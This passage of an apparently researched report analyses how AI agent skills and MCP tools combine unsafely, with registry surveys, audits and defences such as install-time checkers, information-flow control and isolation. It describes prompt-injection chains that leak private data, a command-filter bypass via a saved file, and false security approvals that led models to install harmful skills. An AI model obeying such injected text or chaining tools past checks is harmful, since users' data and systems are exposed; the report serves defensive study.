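Here a is the probability that the agent follows the path in a given situation, and q is the probability that following it leads to harm. If the agent follows a path in 5% of tasks and a fifth of those runs cause harm, r is 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01, or one task in a hundred. A skill can raise either factor. For example, a security review that labels a program safe makes the agent more likely to install it and less likely to examine it first.

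For N paths with an average risk of r, Xie and colleagues estimate the chance that at least one causes harm:

R = 1 − (1 − r)ᴺ

Twenty skills form 380 ordered paths of two different skills and 6,840 of three. If the average risk per path is one in 10,000, R is about 4% for the two-skill paths and about 50% for the three-skill paths. Xie and colleagues present this as an approximation, and it can greatly overstate the risk for a single task. An agent follows only a few paths in any one task, so adding paths must lower the average value of a. If the agent follows exactly one path, the total risk can't exceed the q of the most dangerous path, however many others exist.

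The model strongly affects both factors. Xie and colleagues paired skills that find a target with skills that act on it, and the same combinations caused harm in 0% of trials with Claude Opus 4.5 and 91.5% with DeepSeek-V4. These percentages measure r, so they don't separate the model's effect on a from its effect on q. Still, two users with the same tools installed can face very different risks, and changing only the model could alter the risk.

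Attackers make q harder to estimate because they choose the wording that works best and can keep trying. An attack that succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 independent attempts. Anthropic commissioned a test of Claude Code's auto mode, in which the software decides which actions to allow. None of the 720 prompt-injection attempts in July 2026 succeeded. Willison welcomed the result but wanted independent confirmation, and suggested an attack that the test might not represent: a software package whose ordinary-looking set-up instructions tell the agent to run a second, malicious package.

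## How often public tools and skills combine unsafely

A list of forbidden capabilities can show that two tools would be dangerous together, but not how many of the tools people can download form such combinations. Several research groups have searched public registries to find out. Their main figures range from 4% to 31%, largely because they variously counted pairs of skills, chains of tools inside one server, or single tools that could become part of a chain across servers. None of the groups examined what people had installed.

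### Pairs of skills on ClawHub

ClawHub is the public registry for an open-source agent called OpenClaw. Wang and colleagues, who drew up the policy of ten forbidden sets, tried to download all 5,128 skills listed there and obtained 1,520. They had a record of 286 of the failures. On a second attempt they retrieved 269 of those skills, so most of the recorded failures came from faults in their own software. They don't know whether the other missing skills resemble the ones they analysed.

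A program labelled each skill with up to eight capabilities, such as reading files, sending data to the network or using passwords and keys. It searched the skill's instructions and code for fixed patterns of text. On these labels, 869 skills had a forbidden set of capabilities by themselves. The other 651 passed, and they form this many pairs:

651 × 650 / 2 = 211,575

The program flagged 47,075 of the skill pairs (22.25%) because the two skills together had a forbidden set of capabilities that neither had alone. Almost all of these pairs depended on the label for sending data. Without it, the flagged share would fall below 2%.

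Wang and colleagues looked only at pairs, which is enough under their policy because every forbidden set of capabilities either is or contains a forbidden pair. But the policy leaves out exposure to untrusted content, one of the three parts of Willison's trifecta.

The labels themselves are unreliable. The program responds to a sentence in the instructions as readily as to working code, so a skill that advertises "no API keys needed" can get the label for using credentials. As a check, Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled 50 of the skills separately. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

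κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of skills on which the two agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 60% and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.2. Kappa is 1 for full agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance.

The average kappa over the eight capabilities was 0.169, which statisticians conventionally call slight agreement. The label for sending data had the highest kappa, at 0.50, but the label for reading files had only 0.03. This is a serious weakness because 72% of the flagged pairs combine reading files with sending data. We can't tell from a low kappa which side was wrong, so the flagged pairs needed a closer look.

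### What the audit found

Wang and colleagues sampled 20 hits for each forbidden set. A hit is a pair of skills together with one set that it matches. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 judged each hit, and a person then made the final decision after examining both skills, the matching text and the models' verdicts. A hit counted as a real risk if both skills had the capabilities in question and the harm was plausible.

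| Forbidden combination | Flagged pairs | Real risks among 20 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Read files, send data | 33,708 | 2 |
| Read environment settings, send data | 17,808 | 5 |
| Use credentials, send data | 13,568 | 5 |
| Use credentials, read files, send data | 6,996 | 5 |
| Read system information, send data | 2,968 | 3 |
| Read environment settings, start programs | 1,176 | 9 |
| Write files, start programs | 1,022 | 5 |
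| Use the network, write files, start programs | 797 | 2 |
| Use credentials, send data, start programs | 779 | 2 |
| Accept network connections, start programs | 56 | 1 |

When each combination is weighted by its number of flagged pairs, the audit found that 18.2% of the hits were real risks, with a 95% confidence interval from 11.3% to 27.4%. Similarly, most of the flagged IFTTT rules turned out to pose little danger.

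The top row of the table has 43% of the weight but, like every other row, is based on only 20 cases. If the auditor had accepted four of those cases instead of two, the overall figure would have been 22.5%. There was also only one auditor, who could see the models' verdicts. The two models agreed on 159 of the 200 cases, and the auditor upheld their verdict every time. The models may have been right in all of these cases, but their agreement may also have influenced the auditor. A second auditor who couldn't see the verdicts could help settle this.

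The audit covered only flagged pairs, so it could remove false alarms but not find risks the program had missed. Wang and colleagues describe 22.25% as a ceiling, which holds only if few of the 164,500 pairs the program passed are dangerous. Nobody has checked a sample of those pairs.

### From hits to an installation of ten skills

The 18.2% is a share of hits, and a pair that matches three forbidden sets counts as three hits. The flagged pairs have 78,878 hits in total, an average of 1.68 per pair. At 18.2%, about 14,400 of those hits would be real. The number of risky pairs depends on how the real hits are spread across pairs. If each risky pair had one real hit, there would be about 14,400 risky pairs, or 6.8% of all pairs. If each had three, 2.3% of all pairs would be risky.

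Wang and colleagues assume that all of a pair's hits are real or none are, and apply the 18.2% directly to the flagged pairs. They therefore estimate that 4.05% of all pairs, or about 8,600, are risky. This in effect assigns each risky pair the average of 1.68 real hits. They acknowledge that the true rate could be lower, because real hits probably cluster. For instance, a pair that can use credentials, read files and send data also matches two of the shorter sets.

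For someone with ten skills that each pass on their own, the calculation is short:

10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs

45 × 0.0405 ≈ 1.8 risky pairs

The lower rate gives about 1.0 risky pairs and the higher rate about 3.1. The count grows roughly with the square of the number of skills installed, so five skills would have 0.4 risky pairs on average and twenty would have 7.7. These are averages over many random installations. Each skill in a set of ten belongs to nine of the 45 pairs, so some installations would have several risky pairs and others none.

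People don't install skills at random, though. If five of the ten skills can only read files and the other five can only send data, 25 of the 45 pairs match a forbidden set, but none match if all ten can only send data. Someone who installs skills to process invoices may well want some that read documents and others that send them, which would raise the number of matches. People also copy popular setups, so a risky pair in one affects many more people than you would expect from its share of the 211,575 pairs.

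Ten skills are also unlikely to all pass individually, because 57% of the ClawHub sample failed. Ten skills drawn from the whole sample would include between five and six that failed, on average. Only about eight of the 45 pairs would consist of two skills that passed, and those eight would include about 0.3 risky pairs on average. Single skills are therefore the first concern for someone who installs skills without screening them. Combinations matter most to people who already screen each skill and believe that this makes them safe.

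For MCP servers, researchers could replace random draws with real configurations. *MCP-Eco* matched 5,975 of its 9,200 declarations to known servers, giving 5,138 distinct project-server links. Researchers could use its tool descriptions to label the capabilities of each project's servers and check the combination directly. But nobody has measured how many of the matches are correct, and a project may declare a server it never uses.

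### Chains inside one server

*Agent Smith in Action* produced the largest count of tool combinations, from 10,121 MCP servers with 90,200 tools that its researchers collected between April and July 2025. Their program, SCAN-MCP, works as follows:

1. It finds the code behind each tool on a server.
2. A language model identifies where data enters the tool and which sensitive operations the tool performs.
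3. For every ordered pair of tools on the server, the model judges whether one could produce something the other uses, such as a file, or create a condition that the other needs.
4. The program joins these links into chains of two to four tools. It keeps the chains that start with untrusted input and end in an operation that could do damage.
5. The model drafts a way to exploit each remaining chain, which becomes a report. Single tools with a dangerous flow of their own go through a similar process.

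SCAN-MCP issued 27,123 reports, of which 8,422 (31%) concerned chains. The 31% is a share of reports, not of servers or tools, and the researchers warn against using it to measure how common the problem is.

In one chain, a server had a command tool that refused certain dangerous commands and a file tool that could save any text. An attacker could use the file tool to save a forbidden operation in a file, then have the command tool run it. The command tool checked only the command to run the file, which looked harmless. In another chain, browser tools opened an attacker's page and used its upload button to send a private file from the user's computer. The vendor first considered this outside its security scope, but about two weeks later it changed how the tool handled files.

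To check the reports' accuracy, the researchers sampled 100 servers and tested all 150 reports about them in an isolated environment. They confirmed 105 of the 130 single-tool reports and 19 of the 20 chain reports. When they ran the final tool of each confirmed chain alone from the same starting state, it never produced the harmful effect. Few other results show so directly that combining tools made the harm possible.

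The 95% confirmation rate may not hold for all 8,422 reported chains. With a sample of only 20 reports, the true share of real chains could be as low as about 75%, and the 19 confirmed chains came from only nine servers. None of the 20 reports concerned a server with 50 or more tools, although such servers account for 31% of the chain reports in the full collection. SCAN-MCP also missed some chains. With its filters off, it reported 96 chains on the same 100 servers, and the researchers confirmed 27 of them.

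More importantly, each of these chains lies within a single server, so SCAN-MCP doesn't measure what happens when a user separately adds tools from different developers. One developer or team usually writes all of a server's tools and could have tested them together. If developers overlook dangerous chains among their own tools, they are unlikely to prevent chains with tools they have never heard of. On the other hand, tools on one server often share files or a browser session, which may make chains easier to form than between servers. The evidence doesn't show which effect is larger.

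The researchers also made the tool calls themselves, so their tests show that a chain works when someone makes the calls in the right order, but not that a model would do so.

### A figure that looks comparable

Hou, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Unsafe by Flow*, searched a larger set of 15,452 server repositories for places where data from an untrusted source reaches a dangerous operation, or where a tool returns untrusted or sensitive data to the agent. They confirmed 118 such paths in 87 servers (0.6% of the repositories). Of these paths, 111 allowed someone to run code on the machine.

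These paths run through the code of individual tools, so the 0.6% doesn't measure how often separately added tools combine badly. The benchmark that Hou and colleagues used to test their program is slightly more relevant. In eight of its 32 known vulnerabilities, a server returned content that later contributed to a harmful action. But most public advisories concern a specific dangerous operation, so these cases aren't a representative sample.

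The two studies of server code also found very different rates of faults in single tools. *Agent Smith in Action* confirmed 105 in 100 servers, while Hou and colleagues confirmed 118 paths in 15,452 servers, a rate more than a hundred times lower. Hou and colleagues manually reviewed only the highest-risk results and applied strict criteria for what to disclose to developers. Given this gap, the raw counts of chains probably also depend heavily on what researchers accept as a problem.

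### Chains across servers

The best evidence on tools from different servers comes from Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*. They looked for tools that could bring in text from outside, read private data, or send data out. These three roles closely match the parts of Willison's trifecta.

Zhao and colleagues collected 12,230 tools from 1,360 servers. Based on the tools' descriptions, 5,666 looked relevant. The researchers tried these in a real client and confirmed that 1,062 tools (8.7% of those collected), on 370 servers (27.2%), could fill at least one of three roles. Only two could fill all three. The true numbers may be higher because about 30% of the servers needed accounts or credentials that were hard to obtain.

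The 27.2% includes every server that could form part of a chain, even if the server has no fault. For example, it counts a mail server that sends mail as its users expect. Whether a user is at risk depends on whether their installed servers together fill all three roles.

If servers are drawn at random from this sample, a calculation like the one for ClawHub gives about a 4% chance of having all three roles with five servers, 21% with ten and 60% with twenty. Real installations may reach all three roles with fewer servers, because tools for fetching web pages, reading files and sending mail are among the most popular, and people often want those jobs done together.

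Zhao and colleagues then built ten chains, nine of them from tools on different servers. In each trial, a user made an ordinary request that led the agent to read a planted prompt injection, and the attack counted as successful if private data reached the intended recipient. They ran every chain ten times in the coding program Cursor, which they had set to act without asking for confirmation. Nine of the ten chains worked at least once, and the best worked eight times, but only 36 of the 100 trials succeeded.

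The chain that never worked combined a web reader, a work-planning tool and a tool that creates folders in a music collection. Zhao and colleagues suggest that attacks are harder when the tools have little to do with each other. Ten chains are too few to establish this. If it's true, random draws of tools understate the danger, because people tend to install tools that suit the same kind of work.

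### Does the combination cause the harm?

A control experiment by Wang and colleagues raises doubts about whether combining skills causes the unsafe behavior. It used pairs of skills that together could download, save and run a program. The researchers put the skills' text in a model's context and asked the model directly to download and run a program. They then repeated the request, changing only the skills. Six models from companies other than Anthropic each answered three times under each condition.

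| Skills in the context | Answers that complied, out of 18 |
|---|---|
| None | 17 |
| One skill from the pair | 12 |
| The other skill from the pair | 11 |
| Two unrelated skills | 12 |
| The full pair | 11 |

Compliance was highest with no skills and tied for lowest with the pair (bottom row), so the pair does not appear to have made the models more willing to comply. The models apparently complied because someone asked them to. The skill texts may have made them more cautious, but six models are too few to be confident of that.

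The choice of model mattered much more. In a related test where the models could issue real commands, Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to download and run the program in all nine trials. Claude Opus 4.7 issued only the download command in eight trials and refused once, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused every time. The other companies' models again only wrote answers. Three of them complied fully in all nine trials, and Qwen3.7-max did so once.

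Even this order changed when the researchers described capabilities in the abstract instead of including real skills. Sonnet 4.6 then attempted a forbidden action in 10 of 27 trials, and Haiku 4.5 did so in 4. A model that refuses in one setting may therefore comply in another with a similar purpose.

These results mean that the 4% is not a rate of actual harm. They don't show that combinations are harmless, because the control tested whether models were willing to do harm, not whether they were able to. The six models had no tools, so a missing capability could not stop them. The Claude models always had a command line, which could download and run programs without any skill. To test the role of capabilities, an experiment would have to remove one, such as every means of sending data, and check whether the harm stops. *Agent Smith in Action* did something similar by running the final tools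 alone, but no model chose the calls.

The control also covered only one of the ten forbidden combinations. That combination accounts for 1.7% of the flagged pairs, and the audit accepted only 2 of its 20 cases. The researchers did not run the control on any Claude model or on the most common combination, reading files and sending data.

Finally, the request was explicit, but many unsafe combinations would matter most when the user asks for something ordinary. In 44 trials with injected instructions, Wang and colleagues saw no Claude model attempt the harmful action. Zhao and colleagues found equally sharp differences between models when they tested one of their cross-server chains in several clients. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each resisted all 75 attempts, while Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked data in 53 of 75. All these tests predate the strongest current models.

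### When another skill changes the outcome

Xie and colleagues' tests, which paired finding skills with acting skills, seem to contradict the control, but the near-zero harm rates for single skills follow largely from the scoring. Across nine models and 150 ordinary-sounding tasks, harm occurred in none of the trials with the finding skill alone, 1.4% with the acting skill alone and 33.6% with both. A trial counted as harmful only if the agent acted on something the finding skill had discovered, a condition that a single skill could hardly meet.

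In another experiment, a fairer test, they asked five models to install a harmful skill, either without any review or after a security-review skill had approved it. The models were able to install the skill in both cases. On average, they did so in 1.1% of trials without the review and 83.9% with it. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most cautious, but its rate still rose from 0% to 25.2%.

Here one skill's output clearly changed what the models were willing to do. The researchers constructed the cases, and the approval was mistaken because the skill was harmful, so the result doesn't show how often public skills mislead an agent in this way. It does show that the control by Wang and colleagues doesn't generalise to every kind of combination, because a reassuring result from another skill made the models more willing to carry out a harmful request, while having the text of two skills in the context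 did not.

In one experiment by Xie and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 caused no harm when it had to combine a finding skill with an acting skill, but in the other it installed the harmful skill in all 401 trials after the false approval. A company that tests its agent only on the first kind of combination could therefore judge the model safe and still be exposed to the second.

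## Checking a composition before it is used

Unsafe combinations would matter less if software could warn people before they ran one. The groupware researchers' platform, FREEVOLVE, recorded every component and connection in a file, so a program could examine a search tool before anyone used it. An agent has no such file before it starts work, because its model connects the parts as it works. A check on an agent therefore has to consider everything the installed parts could do together, or limit what the model can connect.

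### Ports and rules

Many people avoid tailoring a working application because they fear breaking it, and Wulf and colleagues wanted FREEVOLVE to catch mistakes early. *Supporting End-User Tailoring of Component-Based Software*, by Won and Cremers, cites research which found that errors take up about 12% of working time and that experienced users make them too. Won and Cremers wanted checks that would stop people from building something useless and also teach them how the components worked.

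The port types provided part of this checking, because a user could connect only ports of the same type. *Anpassungsumgebung für komponentenbasierte Software* (Won and Wulf, 2003) gives the example that a user could not join the field for a document's name to a result window. Port names also helped users make the right connections. In JavaBeans, the component model that FREEVOLVE built on, all events of one type arrive at the same port. If one button starts a search and another clears the results, the receiving component has to work out which button the user clicked. With separate ports named "start" and "clear", the user can see where to connect each button.

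A second check applied rules that the developers kept outside the components, in files that local experts could edit. Some rules restricted settings: a clock component might support every time zone, but an organisation with offices only in Western Europe could allow just one. Other rules covered the whole composition, such as "all visible components must have the same look" or "if component A is present, B or C must be too". When a composition broke a rule, the tailoring environment marked the component and explained the problem. It could have corrected some mistakes automatically, but Won and Wulf decided against this because they wanted users to learn from them.

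### Following a search result

The most ambitious check followed events through the composition. Suppose a search tool has three components in sequence: a search engine, a filter that removes some hits, and a result window. The tool is useless unless hits reach the window.

Won and Cremers first considered marking each port as essential or optional and checking that every essential port had a connection. The engine's output is essential, since a search without results is pointless. But this check can miss a missing connection when somebody adds a filter whose developer marked none of its ports as essential. The engine's output is now connected to the filter, so the check passes even if the filter's output isn't connected to anything. An administrator could mark the filter's output as essential, but would have to do the same for every new component.

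The researchers therefore also recorded what each component does with an event. A producer creates events that something must use, a consumer uses them, and other components only pass them on. The program translates the composition into a Petri net, a formal model in which tokens move through a network according to fixed rules. For the three components it works like this:

1. The search engine produces a token, which stands for a list of hits.
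2. The filter passes the token on.
3. The result window consumes the token. No token remains, so the composition passes.

If the user deletes the line between the filter and the window, the token gets stuck in the filter and the program reports an error.

The same method can handle a component's required inputs. The engine needs a signal to start, so its count of start signals begins at −1, and a connected button adds the missing 1. A switch that splits the hits into two lists turns one token into two, and both need a consumer. The program also has to check for loops in which components pass a token around forever.

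### Missing connections and unwanted ones

The event-flow check can't protect privacy. In the search tool with the location switch, someone could replace the counter for colleagues' documents with a second result list, which would reveal the documents' names. The check accepts both versions because a counter and a result list both consume search results.

The check would fail even the most private version, in which the user leaves the switch's second output unconnected. Nobody learns anything about colleagues' documents in that version, but a token remains and the program reports an error. Security mostly requires finding connections that should not exist, but the check looks for missing ones.

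A rule could forbid the unwanted connection, but only if someone had anticipated that connection. The rule "Never connect the second output to a result list" would still let a user connect it to a new component that exports hits to a file. The rule "Connect it only to a counter" would prevent this, but it would also rule out harmless components that nobody had written yet.

For agents, an event-flow check could find skills that depend on missing parts, such as a skill whose instructions include filing a ticket, but the user has no ticket tool. It could not detect much else, because the installed tools have no explicit connections to trace.

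### Trying a tool on invented data

Groupware users often can't see what their settings do. For example, someone who gives a colleague access to a folder doesn't see the colleague's screen. Wulf and colleagues found that people checked their settings by asking colleagues to try to open particular documents, which was disruptive and difficult when they worked in different places.

The researchers addressed this with an exploration environment, in which a user could try a function and see its simulated effects on other people's screens. When the user of the search tool switched to this mode, the background changed colour and the tool searched simulated workspaces full of invented documents. The user could add documents to these workspaces and look inside all of them, so when a search found nothing, they could check whether the document was there. If it was, they knew that the tool's configuration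 was at fault.

An exploration environment could expose the privacy fault that the event-flow check misses. A user might put a document called "Transfer request" on an invented colleague's desktop, search for it and see its name in the results. But the user would have to think of testing a colleague's desktop and recognise the result as a problem.

Some components do nothing on their own, so the people who made them could store them with a small example tool. One participant in a trial liked an example enough to adopt it for their daily work. The trial ended before the researchers learned whether people would add examples to their own components.

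The group built exploration environments for three functions: the search tool, a service that notifies people of activity in the groupware, and access control for shared workspaces. Wulf (2000) reported on a workshop that evaluated one of the tools. Wulf and Golombek (2001), in *Exploration Environments*, then ran a laboratory experiment on how the environments affected learning and compared the results with those of a field study. Wulf and colleagues later wrote that both studies showed that exploration environments support tailoring, but gave no figures. This favourable evidence comes from the system's developers and concerns learning, not how many harmful combinations people found. Over about a decade, the group evaluated more than 15 prototypes with some 80 users, so most prototypes probably had few testers.

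Realistic trials take work, because somebody has to model the organisation's users, departments and roles. Wulf and colleagues also warn that the more accurately a trial environment reflects the real workplace, the more it may reveal about the people in it.

### A warning at installation

The closest agent counterpart to FREEVOLVE's rules is the install-time checker that Wang and colleagues propose as part of SkillReact, the framework behind their survey of ClawHub. When a user adds a skill, the checker:

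1. combines the capabilities of the skills already installed,
2. adds the capabilities of the new skill,
3. lists the forbidden combinations that are complete now but were not before, and
4. blocks the installation if any of these is rated critical, gives a warning if there are only less serious ones, and otherwise allows it.

If the user has a skill that can only read files and adds one that can only send data, the checker warns the user, because the risk is rated high but not critical. If the user then adds a skill that uses stored passwords, the installation could leak those too. This risk is rated critical, so the checker blocks the new skill. A second mode lists each installed skill that forms a forbidden pair with the new one, along with the text that led to the labels.

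Both modes take less than a millisecond per installation with the full collection of 1,520 skills, so a host could easily rerun the checker whenever an MCP server changed its list of tools.

The main drawback is unnecessary warnings. In their audit, the researchers accepted only about one in five of the program's hits as real risks. Applied literally, the blocking rule would also block any mail skill that logs in to an account, even on an agent with nothing else installed. Such a skill needs a password and a network connection, and that combination alone counts as critical.

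In other cases the checker gives too few warnings. It reports a combination only when a skill first completes it, so after a user accepts the warning about reading files and sending data, later skills can do both without triggering another warning. An agent that only gains skills can never trigger more than ten of these reports, one per forbidden combination, no matter how many skills it has. The user could therefore be warned about a trustworthy developer's skill but not about a suspicious one added later. The second mode would still list new pairs, so a host should show its results as well.

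The checker finds dangerous combinations of capabilities if the labels are correct. It can't detect that two tools overwrite each other's changes, that a loop has formed, or that one tool's description diverts requests from another. It also can't determine whether the host isolates the skills from each other. If the host does, some of the checker's warnings would be unnecessary.

### Starting from possible losses

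Doshi and colleagues begin with the people an agent could harm instead of a general list of forbidden combinations. They adapt System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method that engineers use in aviation and for self-driving vehicles to find hazards that arise when working parts interact. For the agent that revealed a medical appointment while rescheduling a meeting, the analysis has four steps:

1. List the people affected, who are the user and the others invited to the meeting.
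2. Write down what each of them values and turn it into a possible loss. The user values privacy and could suffer a leak, while the others value prompt news and could hear too late.
3. Find behaviour that could cause each loss, such as putting private details in an e-mail.
4. Decide which losses matter enough to prevent, and write requirements for the agent.

The two resulting rules are that an e-mail must leave out anything that should be kept private from its recipient, and that the agent must e-mail everyone invited to an event whenever it changes the event.

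Doshi and colleagues want a program outside the agent to intercept every tool call and enforce such rules, so that the model can't ignore them. The program could forbid some data flows and sequences of calls, require others, allow some automatically and ask the user about the rest. A rule that requires a step works rather like FREEVOLVE's event-flow check, because both detect when the step is missing. The event-flow check could not forbid an unwanted connection, though.

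Safety rules can interfere with each other just as features do. A strict version of the privacy rule blocks all e-mail after the agent has listed the user's events. But the agent has to list the events to find a scheduling conflict, and the second rule then requires it to send e-mails about the change, so it can't obey both rules. Doshi and colleagues suggest less strict versions, such as hiding unrelated events from the model before it writes the message, or allowing only approved templates.

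The privacy rule also covers information derived from private data, which can make it stricter than its designers want. The agent moves the meeting to 3 p.m. because of the appointment, so the new time depends on private information. If the rule covers the new time for that reason, the agent needs the user's permission to announce it, even though announcing it is the purpose of the task. To allow the announcement without asking the user, someone has to decide that a new meeting time reveals little enough to share.

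To test the approach, Doshi and colleagues described the agent, its tools and the rules in Alloy, a language for formal models. A program searched all possible runs up to a fixed length and quickly found a leak without the rules but none with them. Under the rules, the agent could still create an event, move it and notify the participants. This shows that the rules can block the leak without making the agent useless, if real tools behave as the model assumes. When they published the paper in January 2026, the researchers had not yet built the program that would enforce the rules on a working agent.

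The analysis takes people's time, and Doshi and colleagues recommend it for agents with a narrow job, since it is hard to state precise requirements for an assistant that can do anything. It is therefore least suited to agents whose users keep adding servers and skills. The analysis can deal with any kind of interference that the analysts foresee, but no rule will cover a conflict they miss. For example, a rule that the agent must reread a customer's record before saving it would prevent one tool from restoring an address that another had just changed.

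### One rule for a mail reader and a web-request tool

To enforce rules about private data, a program must know which data are private. Information-flow control attaches labels to data and blocks operations that would send the data to a forbidden destination. Doshi and colleagues propose that MCP servers label what each tool can do, whether its data are confidential, and whether its output is trustworthy. MCP has only optional hints, which a client can't rely on. A company can probably trust the labels on its own tools, but a dishonest developer in a public registry could mislabel a tool that sends data out.

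One of their rules blocks private data from reaching any tool that can write to the outside world. Suppose an agent has a mail reader, whose results are private, and a web-request tool, which can send data out in the address it requests. The result depends on whether the program labels the model's whole context or each value separately:

| What the agent tries to do | One label for the whole context | A label for each value |
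|---|---|---|
| Look up the weather in Oslo before reading any mail | Allowed | Allowed |
| Read mail, then look up the weather in Oslo, which the user had named | Blocked | Allowed |
| Obey an instruction in an e-mail to send a password-reset code to a stranger's website | Blocked | Blocked |
| Track a parcel, at the user's request, with the number in a shop's e-mail | Blocked | Blocked |

The third row is a prompt injection, and the rule blocks it however the attacker words the instruction. But the rule can't distinguish the injection from the legitimate task in the last row, which has to send a tracking number from a private e-mail to the delivery company's website, so it blocks that task too.

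The user could approve the request, or an administrator could allow the agent to send tracking numbers to that company. The exception would have to cover only one website and values in the form of a tracking number, because allowing any text from an e-mail would reopen a path for leaks. Somebody would also have to foresee each task that needs an exception, so the agent would lose some of the flexibility that makes it useful.

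The second row shows why labels for individual values are attractive, but they are hard to apply in an ordinary agent. After the model has read the mail and the user's request, a program can't easily tell which one led the model to write "Oslo". The safe assumption is that everything in the context influenced the model's request, but then soon all its requests are labeled private.

### Plans made without reading the mail

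Two systems from 2025 deal with this by keeping data away from the model that chooses the tools. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, place one of them, CaMeL, among designs that separate an agent's "brain" from its "hands". Suppose a user asks CaMeL to send Dana the report that Sam mentions in today's e-mail:

1. One model sees the request but not the e-mail. It writes a short program: find Sam's e-mail, extract the report's name, fetch the report and send it to Dana.
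2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the e-mail and returns the name.
3. The software that runs the program records where each value came from and checks the rules before every tool call.

Sam's e-mail can't add a step to the program, even if it contains the instruction "send all reports to this address", because the program already exists. The e-mail could still cause the second model to return the name of a confidential report, which the program would then fetch for Dana. So the check in step 3 is still necessary, and it needs a rule about who can receive which report.

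CaMeL's program partly replaces the file that FREEVOLVE had and agents usually lack. It sets out how the tools connect before they run, so software can examine the connections. This requires the model to plan without reading the data. It cannot do so for a request such as "do whatever Sam asks in today's e-mail", because the steps depend on the e-mail's contents.

FIDES, the other system, keeps the agent's usual loop. It can store a tool's result under a name that the model can pass to another tool without seeing the content. If the model has to read the content, the model's context takes on the content's label, and the rules restrict later calls based on that label. This suits tasks where the next step depends on what the agent finds, but reading one private e-mail may block a web request that the user wanted.

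Work in 2026 has continued in this direction. Jing and colleagues mention AgentVisor and Parallax as newer designs that enforce boundaries through an agent's structure instead of relying on instructions to the model. Wang and colleagues describe another approach, which gives every value a budget of permitted uses. When values are combined, the result keeps only the uses that all its sources allow. For example, if the agent may show a private note to the user or save it, and may show text from a public web page to the user or send it out, then it may only show a summary of both to the user. Adding tools gives an agent all of their capabilities, but under this approach combining data never adds permissions.

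These systems are best at stopping leaks and preventing text in one tool's output from taking control of another tool. They offer less protection against text in tool descriptions, because the planning model has to read those to plan. They also don't stop two tools from competing for a request or overwriting the same record, because this can happen even when every value has the right label.

A program's choices can also leak information. For example, it might open one public page if a private e-mail contains "yes" and another if it contains "no". Neither address contains private text, but the owner of the pages learns the answer. The software must therefore also apply the e-mail's label to the choice of page, which blocks more legitimate tasks.

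### Keeping tools apart

A simpler approach is to stop tools from sharing a context. Jing and colleagues treat isolation as a general principle with five boundaries: between the agent and its user, its tools, its actions, other agents, and its environment.

The calendar agent could be split into two agents with separate contexts, one that reads and changes events and one that sends e-mail. The first gives the second only a form with the work meeting's identifier and new time. The form has no field for the private appointment's title, so the title can't get into the message. The calendar tools' descriptions and long results can't distract the agent that sends e-mail either.

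The protection depends on which fields the form has. If a developer adds a free-text field for the reason, the first agent could write "clash with medical appointment" in it. Jing and colleagues cite research in which one compromised agent passed malicious instructions to others through ordinary messages, and warn that shared memory can also spread them. Splitting an agent in two therefore creates a new connection that needs its own restrictions.

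Isolation is also less convenient. If the user wants to tell a close colleague why the meeting moved, the second agent can't include the reason because the form doesn't pass it on. Every new kind of cooperation between tools needs another field or an exception, whereas a shared context would allow it without preparation. Using two contexts may also require more calls to the model.

Wang and colleagues recommend similar measures for skills. Registries could require each skill to declare which files and websites it needs, and the host could keep skills from sharing a context unless the user allowed it. But separate contexts don't help when tools affect each other outside the agent. A sales tool and a billing tool may change the same customer record even if neither receives the other's results, just as the heater and window rules affected each other only through the room's temperature.

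### Trial runs for agents

A trial run can reveal kinds of interference that labels don't show, because it includes the model that will connect the tools. The owner of an agent could give it a simulated mailbox and calendar, run some typical tasks and look at the results, much as a groupware user can in an exploration environment. The run might expose a loop, an overwritten record or a new tool that takes over requests meant for another.

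The simulation has to reproduce the connections between tools in the outside world. If the sales tool and the billing tool each get a separate invented copy of the customer's record, neither can undo the other's change, and the test will pass. The simulated calendar also needs an appointment with a private title. Copying the user's real calendar would provide one but put real private data into the test.

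In their later trials with Claude models, Wang and colleagues started each trial in an empty folder and removed the user's own settings, stored memory and other skills, so that nothing else could influence the result. This is good practice for comparing models, but someone who wants to know whether a new skill works with the rest of their agent has to keep those settings and skills, because they are part of the composition.

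Trials also miss rare faults. A fault that affects 1% of tasks has an 18% chance of appearing in 20 independent trials, and raising that chance to 95% takes about 300 trials. In one of Wang and colleagues' smaller tests, a Claude model attempted no harmful action in 24 trials. At the usual 95% confidence level, that result is consistent with a true rate of almost 12%. Each trial requires model calls, and the owner may have to repeat the whole series after adding a tool or changing the model.

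More trials don't help if they all resemble each other. Jing and colleagues note that many systems look safer in single-exchange tests than in realistic sessions, where an attacker can steer the model gradually or plant instructions in its memory. A useful trial therefore has to run as long as a real task, and testers have to compare the mailbox, calendar and other data before and after it.

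## Who connects the parts, and who is watching

Installation warnings and trial runs will not catch every fault, so someone has to notice the rest during use. In tailored groupware, this was usually the person who had connected the components. In an AI agent, the model connects the tools again for each task, often while the user is doing something else.

### Connections that last for one task

Someone who got strange results from a groupware search tool could open it and follow the lines connecting its components. Wulf and colleagues point out that most other tools for building software from components didn't allow this, because they produced a single finished program.

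An agent has no such lines, and its path can change from week to week. Suppose an office manager asks an agent every Monday to send the latest budget to the finance director. One week the model finds the file on the shared drive. The next week it looks in the mailbox first, finds an older draft attached to a message, and sends that. The request, tools and permissions were the same both times, so the fault lies in the path the model took, which it may not take again for weeks.

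This makes it harder to learn from faults. A wrongly connected search tool gives the same wrong result every time, so its user can show the problem to a colleague and see whether a change helps. If the agent picks the old draft in one run in five, the manager might reword the request and try again. Even if the new wording has no effect, the next three runs have a 51% chance of all being good.

Repairs to an agent are also less precise than repairs to a groupware tool, where moving one line fixed the fault until somebody changed it again. The manager can tell the agent always to use the shared drive, but the model may not follow this instruction, or may follow it even when the right file is in the mailbox. Disconnecting the mailbox would prevent the fault, but the agent could no longer do anything useful with mail. The most reliable repair is probably a script that fetches the budget from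 the drive every Monday. The script goes back to storing the connections and gives up the agent's flexibility for this one task.

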